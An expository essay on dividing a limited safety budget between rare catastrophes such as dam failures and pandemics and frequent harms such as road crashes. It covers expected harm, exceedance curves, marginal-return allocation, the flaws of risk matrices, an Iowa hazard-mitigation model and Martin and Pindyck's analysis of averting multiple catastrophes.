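# Dividing a Safety Budget Between Rare Disasters and Frequent Harms

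## The choice between rare and frequent hazards

Anyone who pays for safety has to divide limited money, staff and attention among different hazards. Some, like falls at work or crashes at a road junction, happen often and do modest damage each time. Others, such as a dam failure or a reactor accident, may never happen during the careers of the people who guard against them, but could kill hundreds or thousands if they did. Decision theory and risk analysis offer ways to compare the two kinds, and critics have suspected people of giving rare disasters too much weight or too little. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, asks whether public officials overreact to improbable but conspicuous dangers, such as nuclear power, and do too little about voluntary risks. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), argues for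 precautions against worst cases and points out that people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss adds to expected harm, even when it is very unlikely.

A year later Sunstein illustrated the choice with three invented environmental problems, which Rheinberger and Treich (2016) quote in full in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. One has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people and otherwise kills nobody. Another has a 50% chance of killing 400 people and a 50% chance of killing nobody. The third will certainly kill 200 people. Each problem therefore has an expected toll of 200 deaths. The government can eliminate all three at a specified cost, and the question is which it should eliminate first if it initially has enough money for only one.

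Sunstein would begin with the one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million people, though he fears that in practice this problem may come last. That many people were about two-thirds of the population of the United States, and he holds that losing them would do much more than a million times the social harm of losing 200. Both problems average 200 deaths, but this doesn't rule out either order. The average doesn't settle whether a loss on that scale counts for more than its number of deaths. It also depends on a probability that nobody could check by counting past cases. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the average would be 2,000 deaths and the two problems would no longer be equal. If preventing the 200 certain deaths cost a tenth as much as removing the remote catastrophe, a government might reasonably start there and still have most of its money left.

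### Frequency, severity and expected harm

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) distinguish it from risk, which also includes the likelihood that the harm will occur. In their example, the ocean is the same hazard for everyone, but crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat and a small one on the liner Queen Elizabeth. They say safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, but never zero.

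The other terms are easier to explain with numbers from an invented county that has a set of dangerous road junctions and an ageing dam. *Frequency* is how often a harmful event happens per year, and *severity* is how much harm it does. The junctions have 0.8 crashes a year that kill one person (four in every five years) and 0.1 a year that kill two. Engineers foresee three kinds of failure at the dam. A jammed gate would flood a campsite and kill 10 people, at a frequency of 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years on average. A partial breach would kill 100, at 0.003 a year. A full collapse would kill 1,000, at 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years.

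*Expected harm* is the average harm per year. To find it, multiply the severity of each possible event by its frequency and add up the results:

- Junctions: (0.8 × 1) + (0.1 × 2) = 1 death a year
- Dam: (0.02 × 10) + (0.003 × 100) + (0.0005 × 1,000) = 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 death a year

So the two hazards tie, as Sunstein's problems do. (His are one-off chances and these are yearly rates, but the multiplication works in the same way.)

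Multiplying probability by severity makes sense only if severity is an amount of harm. In *Risk Assessment*, Montz, Tobin and Hagelman (2017) multiply probability by magnitude for three earthquakes, of magnitude 7.5, 3.75 and 1.5, with yearly probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. The product is 0.075 in each case, yet the earthquakes would probably have quite different impacts. Montz and her colleagues conclude that a neat formula cannot capture a natural hazard, since the product leaves out how many people are exposed and how much they stand to lose. They are right about this formula, but the products are equal partly because earthquake magnitude is logarithmic, so a 7.5 is enormously stronger than a 3.75, not twice as strong. Counting deaths or money instead of magnitude fixes this, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty in Sunstein's problems, where the expected deaths really are equal.

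### Two hazards on one curve

What the average hides, an *exceedance curve* brings back. It is a graph of how often per year losses of at least a given size occur, and when the losses are deaths analysts call it an F-N curve. Kaplan and Garrick explain how to build one. List the possible events in order of increasing damage, then add up their likelihoods from the bottom of the list, so that each line carries the total for events at least that bad. For the county, this gives:

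| Deaths in a single event | Junctions: events per year | Dam: events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.9 | 0.0235 |
| 2 or more | 0.1 | 0.0235 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 0.0235 |
| 100 or more | 0 | 0.0035 |
| 1,000 or more | 0 | 0.0005 |

A graph of these figures has two lines, with the number of deaths on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency on the vertical axis. The line for the junctions starts high on the left and drops to zero after two deaths. The line for the dam starts nearly forty times lower, stays flat up to 10 deaths, and then falls in steps until it ends at 1,000. The lines cross between two and three deaths. The junctions are the more frequent cause of death up to that point, and the dam is the only cause beyond it.

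The area under each line is the expected harm. For the junctions it is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The dam's line is 0.0235 high across the first ten deaths, 0.0035 across the next ninety and 0.0005 across the next nine hundred, so its area is also 1. On such a graph, Sunstein's problems would appear as three rectangles of equal area. The first would be 200 deaths wide and 1 high (certainty), the second 400 wide and 0.5 high, and the third 200 million wide and one-millionth high.

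Equal areas can mean very different experiences. Over thirty years the junctions would kill about thirty people, in a steady series of crashes that everyone in the county would know about. Over the same thirty years there is roughly an even chance that the dam would kill nobody at all. Half of its expected harm comes from the full collapse, an event that no living person is likely to see. (When the few largest events make up much of the total in this way, statisticians speak of a heavy tail.)

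To decide where to spend, the county also needs to know the *marginal return*, the expected harm averted by the next unit of money or effort. Suppose another $1 million a year would avert 0.05 deaths a year at the junctions and 0.02 at the dam. The marginal return is then two and a half times higher at the junctions, although the two hazards are equally large. The return at the junctions may fall as the county spends more there. Once the worst junction has its roundabout, the next million goes to a quieter junction and may avert only 0.01 deaths a year.

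A *fixed budget* is a total that stays the same however the county divides it. If the total is $10 million and the county spends $4 million on the dam, it has $6 million left for the road junctions. Spending another million on the dam would leave $5 million for the junctions.

### Where the approach came from

Much of this way of thinking grew out of the argument over nuclear power. In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", published in *Science* in 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from statistics how much danger society had already accepted. He estimated that conventional electric power caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt station. He treated that figure as a rough social balance of harms and benefits, and used it as a criterion for nuclear plants.

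The method is attractive because it relies on what people have lived with rather than what they tell an interviewer. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) presents psychometric surveys and the analysis of recorded statistics as the two ways to find out what risks a society will accept. But recorded statistics are weak evidence of acceptance. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, identify two assumptions behind the inference: that people accepted past risks and would accept the same risks in future, and that they were well informed about them. They write that neither assumption is generally valid. A death rate also depends on how much it would have cost to lower it, and on whether the people who gained from the activity had more political power than the people who bore the risk.

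In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British reactor-safety specialist, suggested a limit of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year. He also drew a line on a graph of an accident's estimated frequency against its size, measured in curies of radioactive iodine-131 released. Accidents above the line were unacceptable. As Griesmeyer and Okrent describe it, the line had a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic scales, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer. With a slope of −1, it would have had to be only ten times rarer, and frequency multiplied by size would have been the same all along the line. Farmer's steeper slope therefore required large releases to contribute less to the total expected release than small ones. Later British papers used a slope of −1, which removed this extra strictness toward large releases.

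To help in choosing sites, Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk to any one member of the public from a reactor that conformed to the line. However, the line made no allowance for the population around the plant, and a given release does far more harm beside a city than on an empty coast.

Farmer's line is a boundary that someone chose between tolerable and intolerable accidents. It looks much like an exceedance curve, which estimates how often losses will happen and can be wrong. Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, warns against confusing such boundaries with curves of probability.

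Kaplan and Garrick (1981) combined these pieces into one definition of risk. They propose that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Together, the answers for each scenario form a triplet of scenario, likelihood and damage, and the risk is the complete set of triplets. For the dam, one triplet is "full collapse, 0.0005 a year, 1,000 deaths". They reject the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap whenever the products match. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still cites their definition for the practice of computing both the probability and the consequences of failure, and describes risk by the whole distribution of outcomes.

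Their paper went further on two points that matter most for rare hazards. First, analysts seldom know a frequency exactly, so Kaplan and Garrick replace the single curve with a family of curves. An engineer might then state with 90 per cent confidence that a full collapse of the dam happens no more often than once in 500 years, while thinking once in 2,000 years more likely. Second, critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the American government's 1975 assessment, had objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category called "other" and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing of the kind has happened yet. This is better than ignoring unlisted scenarios, but the estimate's value depends on how long people have been watching. Twenty years without an event are poor evidence about one expected once in a thousand years.

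### What the county still has to decide

When two exceedance curves cross, as the county's do, Kaplan and Garrick hold that one cannot readily call either risk bigger. Giving every size of loss a weight and averaging would force a ranking, but they think this discards a great deal of information. They would rather ask what the safer option costs and what else the money could buy, perhaps a larger reduction in risk through safer cars or cleaner drinking water. Their advice is sensible, but it combines four questions that need different kinds of evidence.

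The county can estimate the risk at the junctions by counting crashes, but its estimate for the dam depends on engineers' models, partial failures elsewhere and judgement. If a full collapse were expected once every 500 years rather than once every 2,000, the expected harm from the dam would be 2.5 deaths a year instead of 1, and the county could not discover the mistake from local records in time.

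The choice depends partly on how much the next dollar would reduce each risk. A large risk may have no affordable remedy, and a remedy may do less than it seems to. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe coal and oil power stations where building taller chimneys was a cheaper way to protect the neighbours' health than removing more sulphur from the smoke. The sulphur then stayed in the air longer, more of it turned into sulphate, and it fell as acid rain far away. Anyone who measured the benefit only near the chimney would have overstated it. They also report a suggestion that spending cannot reduce any facility's total risk below a certain level, because making the safety equipment injures people too.

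Sunstein departs from the plain average on whether large losses deserve extra weight. People can disagree about this even when they agree on the frequency and toll of every event. Montz and colleagues mention a proposal to raise an event's magnitude to a power that represents social values, and acknowledge that choosing the power is the difficult part.

Griesmeyer and Okrent begin from the premise that society has limited resources for reducing risk, but they also point out that the United States had many separate regulatory agencies with no uniform approach. If a nuclear regulator decides not to require some spending on reactors, that money does not automatically go to road safety or drinking water. The amount by which spending on one hazard reduces what another receives is its *displacement*, and it can reverse a decision. If the county's extra million for the dam comes entirely from the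 junctions, it prevents 0.02 deaths a year, but the junction work would have prevented 0.05. If a state dam fund pays most of the bill and the junctions lose only $200,000, the lost junction work would have prevented about 0.01, so the same dam work saves lives on balance.

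## Dividing a fixed budget by risk reduction per dollar

Without a state fund to help with the dam, the county has to divide a fixed budget to minimize the remaining expected harm. The standard rule is to divide the money so that one more dollar would reduce expected harm by the same amount on every hazard that receives funding.

If the last $1,000 spent on the junctions averts more deaths than the last $1,000 spent on the dam, the county could save lives at no extra cost by moving $1,000 from the dam to the junctions. Each such move narrows the gap between the two returns, because the return at the junctions falls as they get more money and the return at the dam rises as it gets less. Once the returns are equal, moving more money gains nothing. If even the first dollar for the dam would avert less harm than the last dollar for the junctions, the returns never become equal, and the dam should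 get nothing, however large a hazard it is.

Let H(x) be the expected harm that remains from a hazard after the county spends x on it. The county wants to divide its budget so that the total of H(x) across all hazards is as small as possible. At the best division, the marginal return −H′(x) is the same value λ for every hazard that gets money. For a hazard that gets none, −H′(0) is λ or less. λ is also the harm that one more dollar in the total budget would avert.

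This reasoning assumes diminishing returns. A dam may need a lot of spending before risk falls at all, because a half-built spillway protects nobody. In that case, the budget can be badly divided even when marginal returns are equal, and the county has to compare whole projects.

### A worked example

Two invented hazards each kill an average of 10 people a year. The frequent one causes 100 events a year, with an average of 0.1 deaths each. The rare one has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people. The budget is $10 million a year. Spending $x million a year on a hazard reduces its expected deaths to 10·exp(−kx) a year, where k measures how fast deaths fall with spending. If k is 0.2 for the frequent hazard and 0.1 for the rare one, each additional $1 million prevents about 18% of the remaining expected deaths from the frequent hazard and about 10% of those from the rare one.

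The marginal return is the slope of that curve, 10k·exp(−kx). At the start it is 2 lives per million for the frequent hazard and 1 for the rare one, so the first dollars all go to the frequent hazard. After about $3.5 million its return has dropped to 1, and the rare hazard begins to receive money too. From then on the rare hazard gets two of every three extra dollars, because its return falls half as fast as it is funded. To find where $10 million ends up, set the two returns equal:

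2·exp(−0.2x) = exp(−0.1(10 − x))

Taking logarithms gives x = (1 + ln 2)/0.3, or about 5.6. The frequent hazard gets $5.6 million and the rare one $4.4 million.

| Frequent / rare ($ million) | Deaths left, frequent | Deaths left, rare | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 / 4.4 | 3.23 | 6.47 | 9.70 |
| 5 / 5 | 3.68 | 6.07 | 9.74 |
| 10 / 0 | 1.35 | 10 | 11.35 |
| 0 / 10 | 10 | 3.68 | 13.68 |

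An even split is almost as good as the best one, with a difference of about one death in 24 years. Near the best division, the two returns are so close that moving some money from one hazard to the other changes little. Spending nothing on one of the hazards is much worse, and causes at least 1.6 more deaths a year here.

The calculation uses only the expected harm and the two values of k. The result would be the same if the rare event killed 100 people once in ten years, because the calculation counts 10,000 deaths in one event the same as 10,000 separate deaths.

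The split depends heavily on the probability of the rare event. If it is 1 in 100 a year instead of 1 in 1,000, the hazard kills an average of 100 people a year, and the first dollar spent on it saves lives at a rate of 10 per $1 million. After the full $10 million the rate is still 3.7, against 2 for the first dollar on the frequent hazard, so the whole budget goes to the rare one. The rare hazard gets everything if the event is likelier than about 1 in 184 a year, and nothing if it is less likely than about 1 in 3,700. If the probability were as uncertain as that of a full collapse of the county's dam, between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500 a year, the rare hazard's share could range from $2.0 million to $6.7 million.

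Underestimating the event's probability does more harm than overestimating it by the same factor. If the funder keeps to the 5.6/4.4 split and the event is really ten times likelier than assumed, about 21 more people die each year than under the best division. If the event is ten times less likely, the split leads to only 1.5 more deaths a year than the best division. This is a reason to check a low probability before relying on it, if checking is possible and cheap enough.

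### Ranking hazards by size

Many organisations use a simpler method, listing their hazards by expected harm and spending from the top down. In the example the hazards tie, so the list doesn't show which to fund first. If the probability of the rare event rises slightly, to 1.2 in 1,000, its expected harm becomes 12 deaths a year and it moves to the top. A manager following the list would then spend the whole $10 million on it, leaving 14.4 deaths a year. The best division, close to $5 million each, leaves just under 11. Following the list therefore prevents about 69% of the deaths that the budget could have prevented.

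A hazard's size still matters. If a dollar removes the same percentage of every hazard, spending on the largest one reduces risk the most until it has shrunk to the size of the next largest. A list of hazards ranked by size doesn't show when that happens or how much risk a dollar can remove.

In *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments*, ExxonMobil researchers Tewari and Paiva (2022) consider a plant that can make only a fixed number of safety observations a day. They want more of those observations to go to the hazards with higher expected loss. They score injuries on a scale that rises tenfold at each level, up to 10,000 for an accident that kills several people, and they admit that the values are rather arbitrary. Their approach makes sense if one more observation reduces every hazard by about the same percentage. That may be roughly true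 of ladders, barriers and protective gloves, but an inspector can do much less about a badly designed valve. Tewari and Paiva leave out process and equipment failures because good design usually deals with them. A plant that relied on this method alone would therefore divide its effort among everyday injuries, and would need a separate budget for preventing explosions.

Even funders who consider costs can use them wrongly. According to Pannell Discussions' *Ranking environmental projects 2* (2013), some ranking formulas in use subtract costs from benefits when they should divide by them, and others leave costs out. Suppose one project costs $6 million and averts $10 million of harm, while six smaller ones cost $1 million each and avert $3 million each. Subtraction ranks the large project first because its net gain is $4 million, against $2 million for each small one. But a funder with $6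 million could fund all six small projects and avert $18 million of harm.

In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (2012), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox measured how much this kind of error can matter by simulating budgets that had to cover many possible risk reductions, each with its own cost. He tested formulas common in commercial risk software, such as probability times impact, or threat times vulnerability times consequence. He made the conditions easy for these formulas by drawing their components independently from uniform distributions and letting no risk reduction affect another. Even so, the formulas sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible with the same budget. An index of risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100%, except at the smallest budgets.

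The 60% is the worst result from artificial problems, so it can't be used to estimate how much real agencies lose. A different spread of costs would change the figure. Some loss is to be expected, however, because the simple indices contain no information about what a remedy costs or how well it works.

The exception for small budgets arises because a funder must buy each project whole. With $10 million, a funder might choose among a $6 million project that averts 9 deaths and two $5 million projects that avert 7 each. The $6 million project averts the most deaths per dollar, but it leaves only $4 million, too little for either of the others. Buying the other two would avert 14 deaths. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem. When the budget covers dozens of projects, the money left over is a small part of the total, so ranking projects by deaths averted per dollar works well.

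Projects can also change each other's value. In *Optimal allocation of limited resources among discrete risk-reduction options*, Todinov studies systems with several parallel branches, each of which works only if all its components work. Strengthening one component is therefore worth more if the others in its branch are strong too. He proves that the budget removes the most risk when it goes preferentially to components in the same branch, rather than to components chosen at random across branches.

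Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, identifies another problem with ranking projects, which arises when their results are uncertain and correlated. For example, two flood-warning systems might rely on the same untested forecasting method, which has a 50% chance of working. If it works, each system saves 10 lives, and otherwise neither saves any. A fire-safety programme has an independent 50% chance of saving 9 lives. Ranking by expected lives saved puts both warning systems first, with 5 each against 4.5 for the fire programme, but buying both leaves a 50% chance of saving nobody. Buying one system and the fire programme cuts that chance to 25% and lowers the expected number of lives saved only from 10 to 9.5.

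Cox concludes that ranking fails to maximise the benefit in such cases, and he recommends the methods investors use to diversify a portfolio. His conclusion applies to a funder who maximises expected utility and gives a complete failure more weight than it has in the average. A funder who cares only about the average number of lives saved would still do best to buy both warning systems, because their averages add up whether or not their results are correlated.

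### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of estimating risk numerically. The matrix is a grid with categories of frequency along one side and categories of severity along the other. Each cell has a colour or a label, such as low, medium or high. A safety officer puts each hazard in a cell and reads off its priority. The World Health Organization has adopted the method for acute public health events and drinking water.

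In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed risk matrices mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. Hazards of very different size often share a cell, and sometimes the smaller hazard gets the higher rating. Most important for budgeting, Cox argues that nobody can allocate money effectively from the categories alone, because they include neither the cost nor the effect of any remedy.

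Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Under the American Military Standard 882C, both leaks would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The one-ounce leak is a medium risk overall because its severity counts as negligible, while the 10-pound leak is a high risk because its severity counts as marginal or even critical. But the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

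The many small events add up to the larger total harm, but a risk matrix doesn't show this because its top frequency category has no upper limit. Its lowest category may cover everything from once in a hundred years to once in a million years.

Risk matrices do worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, as with disasters and everyday harms. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's proof with a four-cell grid. A hazard that is high in both frequency and severity is a high risk, one that is low in both is a low risk, and the other two cells are medium. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with the boundary at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.6 then has frequency 0.15, so it is a medium risk, and the product of the two is 0.09. A hazard with severity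 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so it is a low risk, but its product is 0.14. On this line, every medium hazard has a smaller product than every low one. Using the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a low hazard would therefore always give the wrong answer, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

Real hazards don't lie on such a convenient line, so Vatanpour and her colleagues tested the idea on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The low-risk cells contained infections whose calculated risks differed a thousandfold, which confirms Cox's point that hazards of different size can share a rating. The matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones. The researchers could produce a reversal only by adding invented infections from a curve fitted to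 the data. Two of these got a medium rating with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 got a low one. Their conclusion that the problem is real but limited in scope for these data is reasonable, though twelve infections are a small test and the severity scores were the researchers' own judgement.

Defenders of the matrix reply that it was never meant for dividing money. *What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017) describes it as a quick way to start discussion in a workshop and to sort a long list into hazards that need attention now and hazards that can wait. Talbot writes that it hardly matters whether a top-ten hazard ranks third or fourth, and he points out that good statistics are often missing. (He promotes software for building such matrices, so he isn't a neutral source.) The international standard on risk assessment that Vatanpour and colleagues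 cite also lists ease of use and rapid ranking as strengths, but it warns that ratings vary considerably between users.

Talbot calls it folly to allocate resources by the risk matrix alone, and Cox agrees. In Talbot's example, a leaking pipe in an office kitchen might make someone slip. This is a low risk on the matrix, but a plumber costs very little, so the organisation should repair the pipe.

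Users often number the likelihood and consequence categories from 1 to 5 and combine the two numbers. Whether they add or multiply can change the ranking, especially for rare disasters, although Talbot says the two methods give the same practical result. A disaster with likelihood 1 and consequence 5 scores 6 by addition and 5 by multiplication, while a moderate hazard with likelihood 2 and consequence 3 scores 5 by addition and 6 by multiplication. Addition therefore ranks the disaster higher, and multiplication ranks it lower. If each category stands for a tenfold increase, addition is correct, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities themselves. If the categories are only labels for "rare" or "serious", neither calculation means much.

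*How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two randomised online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which matrices were not always better than plain text for presenting risks, despite their reputation for being easy to read. When the scales were nonlinear, labels showing this helped people understand them.

A risk matrix is a reasonable way to choose which twenty of two hundred hazards to estimate properly, as long as someone also reviews the rare, severe hazards individually. Those hazards may be rated low only because the lowest frequency category covers too wide a range.

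### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to find where money or work does the most good, often estimate the marginal return as a product of three factors. *Importance* is the harm averted by solving one per cent of a problem. *Tractability* is the percentage of the problem that a one per cent increase in resources would solve. *Neglectedness* is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase existing resources, so it is high where little money is being spent. Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and gives the harm averted per extra dollar.

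The frequent hazard from the worked example can serve as a check. Solving 1% of it saves 0.1 lives a year. If current spending is $2 million, a 1% increase is $20,000, which would solve about 0.27% of the problem by the formula for remaining harm. That saves about 0.027 lives a year, or 1.34 lives per million dollars. The slope of the curve at $2 million gives the same rate.

The factoring is therefore another way to write the marginal return. It is useful when nobody knows the whole curve, because current spending and the size of a problem are often easier to find than the effect of the next dollar. The difficulty is that tractability depends on how much others have already spent. To treat it as a fixed property of the hazard is to assume that every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem, at any level of spending. Under that assumption, the marginal return is inversely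 proportional to spending, so a hazard that receives $1 million a year would offer four times the return of an otherwise identical one that receives $4 million.

The effect is much weaker on the curve in the worked example. With k at 0.1, the marginal return after $1 million is only 1.35 times the return after $4 million. Tractability on that curve is close to zero when spending is tiny, because a one per cent increase in a tiny budget buys very little risk reduction. It peaks at $10 million and then declines. A funder who treated tractability as constant would greatly overvalue spending on hazards that get very little money. The error is worst at zero spending, where any sum is an infinite percentage increase.

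A hazard may also be short of money because nobody has found a remedy that works, so low spending by itself doesn't show that the next dollar would do much good. Neglectedness is useful for suggesting where to look for high returns, but a funder still has to ask what the extra money would buy. (When hazards are large enough that reducing one changes the value of reducing another, the separate products don't simply add up.)

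### Sixteen hazards in Iowa

*Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (Akbari and MacKenzie, 2025) applies the approach to a real list of projects. The two Iowa State University engineers built a model to help homeland security officials choose among protective measures, and tried it on Iowa. The model covers sixteen hazards, including tornadoes, floods, cyberattacks, bridge failures and epidemics.

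Each hazard has a yearly probability and an average toll in deaths, injuries, property damage, crop damage, power cuts and closed businesses. The researchers took these figures from government databases and the state's own planning scenarios, then converted the tolls to dollars, valuing a death at $11.6 million and an injury at $1.16 million. They assumed a serious dam failure would cause no deaths, because none of the 46 American failures they counted since 1980 had killed anyone.

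The state chooses among 52 projects from Iowa's 2023 emergency plan and funds each one in full or not at all. The computer looks for the set of projects that leaves the lowest expected loss without exceeding the budget. Akbari and MacKenzie had no measurements of how well the projects work, so they converted the letter grades in the state plan into percentages. A project with an A, for example, cuts the losses it addresses by 20%, and one with a D cuts them by 5%. If the project can also make the event less likely, an A lowers the probability by 10%. A second project against the same hazard acts only on what the first one leaves, so returns diminish much as they do on the exponential curve.

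With no projects, the expected loss is $7.62 billion a year. Up to a budget of $900,000, each dollar averts an estimated $2,918 of loss. Spending $1 million reduces the expected loss to about $5.0 billion, and spending $2 million reduces it to about $4.6 billion. Spending beyond that reduces it very little. Funding every project costs $120 million and still leaves an expected loss of about $4.5 billion.

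The cheapest useful projects come first. Protecting wastewater pumping stations from floods costs $24,000, is graded A, and is funded at every budget the researchers tried. With $600,000, the state would also fund training for local communities, tools to help them understand protective measures, and help for towns to join a flood-insurance rating scheme. With $700,000, it would drop the rating scheme and add flood advice for 15 communities and better warning sirens. A $1.8 million programme of wildfire plans, graded D, comes last. Floods are frequent and costly in Iowa, but several flood projects also come near the end because cheaper projects have already removed much of the flood loss.

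The huge early returns need some caution. In the model, an epidemic on the scale of COVID-19 has a probability of about 1% a year and accounts for $6.7 billion of the $7.62 billion expected loss. Floods, with a probability of 45%, account for only about $0.2 billion. Without the epidemic, the expected loss is $903 million, so at least $1.7 billion of the $2.6 billion that the first $1 million averts must be losses from disease. Yet no project on the list specifically targets disease, and only four general measures affect it: training, awareness campaigns, planning tools and software. Akbari and MacKenzie assumed that these were half as effective as targeted projects at reducing losses, but even that is a large effect for a training session to have on a pandemic. If the true effect is close to zero, most of the return disappears, and the two general projects that take up most of a $600,000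 budget may not belong in it.

They also conclude that spending more than $30 million isn't worthwhile, because beyond that point an extra dollar averts less than a dollar of loss. But they compare a project's cost with only one year's expected loss. Levees and floodwater storage last for decades, so counting later years would raise the limit.

To test how much their choice of percentages mattered, Akbari and MacKenzie repeated the calculation with three other ways of converting the grades. They report that 70 to 80% of the selected projects should stay the same. That is reassuring about the conversion, but every version used the state's grades, so a project with an undeserved A would look good in all of them.

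Changing the size of the disasters had a clearer effect. The researchers replaced each disaster's average toll with the state's near-worst-case scenario and kept the probabilities the same. With a $2 million budget, the solution dropped four projects, two of which dealt only with floods, and added backup power for critical facilities and public safe rooms. The safe rooms protect people from tornadoes, which are common in Iowa, and from a major earthquake, which is extremely unlikely there but would be catastrophic.

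## When hazards are too large or too many to judge one at a time

The rules for dividing a budget assume that a dollar is worth the same whatever the county decides. This is safe for roundabouts and spillways, which don't make anyone noticeably poorer. But a programme to prevent pandemics might cost several per cent of everything a society consumes, and a pandemic might cost much more. Paying for one such programme leaves people poorer, so giving up another per cent of consumption hurts more. Preventing one catastrophe also leaves them richer in future, which changes how much they would gain from preventing another.

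Cost-benefit analysis normally approves any project whose benefit exceeds its cost. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) apply it to removing catastrophes. They measure the benefit by society's *willingness to pay*, the largest share of consumption it would permanently give up to be rid of a catastrophe, and the cost by the share it would actually have to give up. They show that society can do best by leaving some catastrophes alone, even when removing any one of them on its own would be worth the cost.

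Safety projects can't always be judged one at a time, because each can change the value of the others. The combined effect of two projects on welfare is the sum of their separate effects plus a term for this interaction. The interaction is close to zero for a flood dam in one valley, but for projects that change a whole society's consumption, it can be large enough to reverse a decision made by judging each project alone.

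### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

Martin and Pindyck's simplest example has two dates, today and a future date. Consumption is 1 at both dates if no catastrophe strikes. Each of two catastrophes is certain to halve later consumption unless society averts it. If society averts neither, later consumption falls to a quarter.

Welfare at each date is −1/C, where C is consumption, so a loss lowers welfare more when people are already poor. Falling from 1 to a half lowers welfare by 1, and falling from a half to a quarter lowers it by 2. Averting a catastrophe requires society to give up a share of its consumption at both dates.

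If society does nothing, total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. Averting one catastrophe for free would raise it to −1 − 2 = −3. If society gives up a share w of its consumption to do this, welfare is −3/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 0.40. Society would therefore give up at most 40% of its consumption to avert one catastrophe. Averting both for free would raise welfare to −2, and the same calculation gives a willingness to pay of 60% for the pair. This is less than twice 40% because a further sacrifice reduces welfare more when society has already given up 40%.

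Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Both projects pass the usual test, since 35 is less than 40.

| Catastrophes averted | Share of consumption left after paying | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | −5.00 |
| One | 65% | −4.62 |
| Both | 42% | −4.73 |

Averting exactly one hazard is best, though averting both is better than averting neither. After sacrificing 40% to remove the first, society would sacrifice up to 60% in total to remove the second as well. The extra 20 percentage points are a third of what it has left, and the second project costs more than that, at 35% of what is left.

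If only one catastrophe threatened, society would pay 33% to avert it. A second catastrophe raises this to 40%, because it would leave people poorer, and they would then value the saved consumption more.

### Benefits add and costs multiply

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, consumption grows steadily and several kinds of catastrophe strike randomly and independently. Each kind can recur, and each occurrence permanently removes some fraction of consumption. Relative risk aversion, written η, determines how much more a loss hurts when people are poor. The two-date example uses η = 2, and economists commonly use values between 2 and 5.

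To compare projects, Martin and Pindyck convert willingness to pay (w) and cost (τ) into units of welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

K is the proportional loss of welfare from giving up a share τ of consumption, and B is the same for a share w. When η is 2, a cost of 20% gives a K of 0.25 and a cost of 50% gives a K of 1, so K rises faster than the cost itself. In the full model, the B of several catastrophes together is the sum of their separate Bs. The costs compound, because each one takes a share of what the others have left. Society should choose the set of catastrophes with the highest value of

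V = (1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of all the (1 + K)s)

Doing nothing gives a V of 1. Averting only catastrophe 2 raises V if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1. If society already plans to avert catastrophe 1, averting catastrophe 2 as well raises V only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁, so the more society gains from the first project, the higher the ratio the second needs.

This can exclude the project that looks best. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, η is 2 and there are three catastrophes. Averting the first costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption, so K is 0.5 and B is 1. Averting each of the other two costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths, so K is 0.25 and B is 0.6.

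| Set averted | V |
|---|---|
| First only | 1.33 |
| Second only | 1.28 |
| First and second | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

If society could avert only one catastrophe, it should choose the first, but the best set to avert leaves it out. Averting the second and third together costs 36% of consumption, only slightly more than averting the first alone, and their combined B is 1.2, compared with 1 for the first. Once society has averted those two, averting the first is worthwhile only if its B/K ratio is above 2.2, and its ratio is 2.

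Someone who started with the best project and kept adding the next best would stop with the first and second projects. Since V measures consumption directly when η is 2, this mistake would permanently reduce consumption by about 1.5%.

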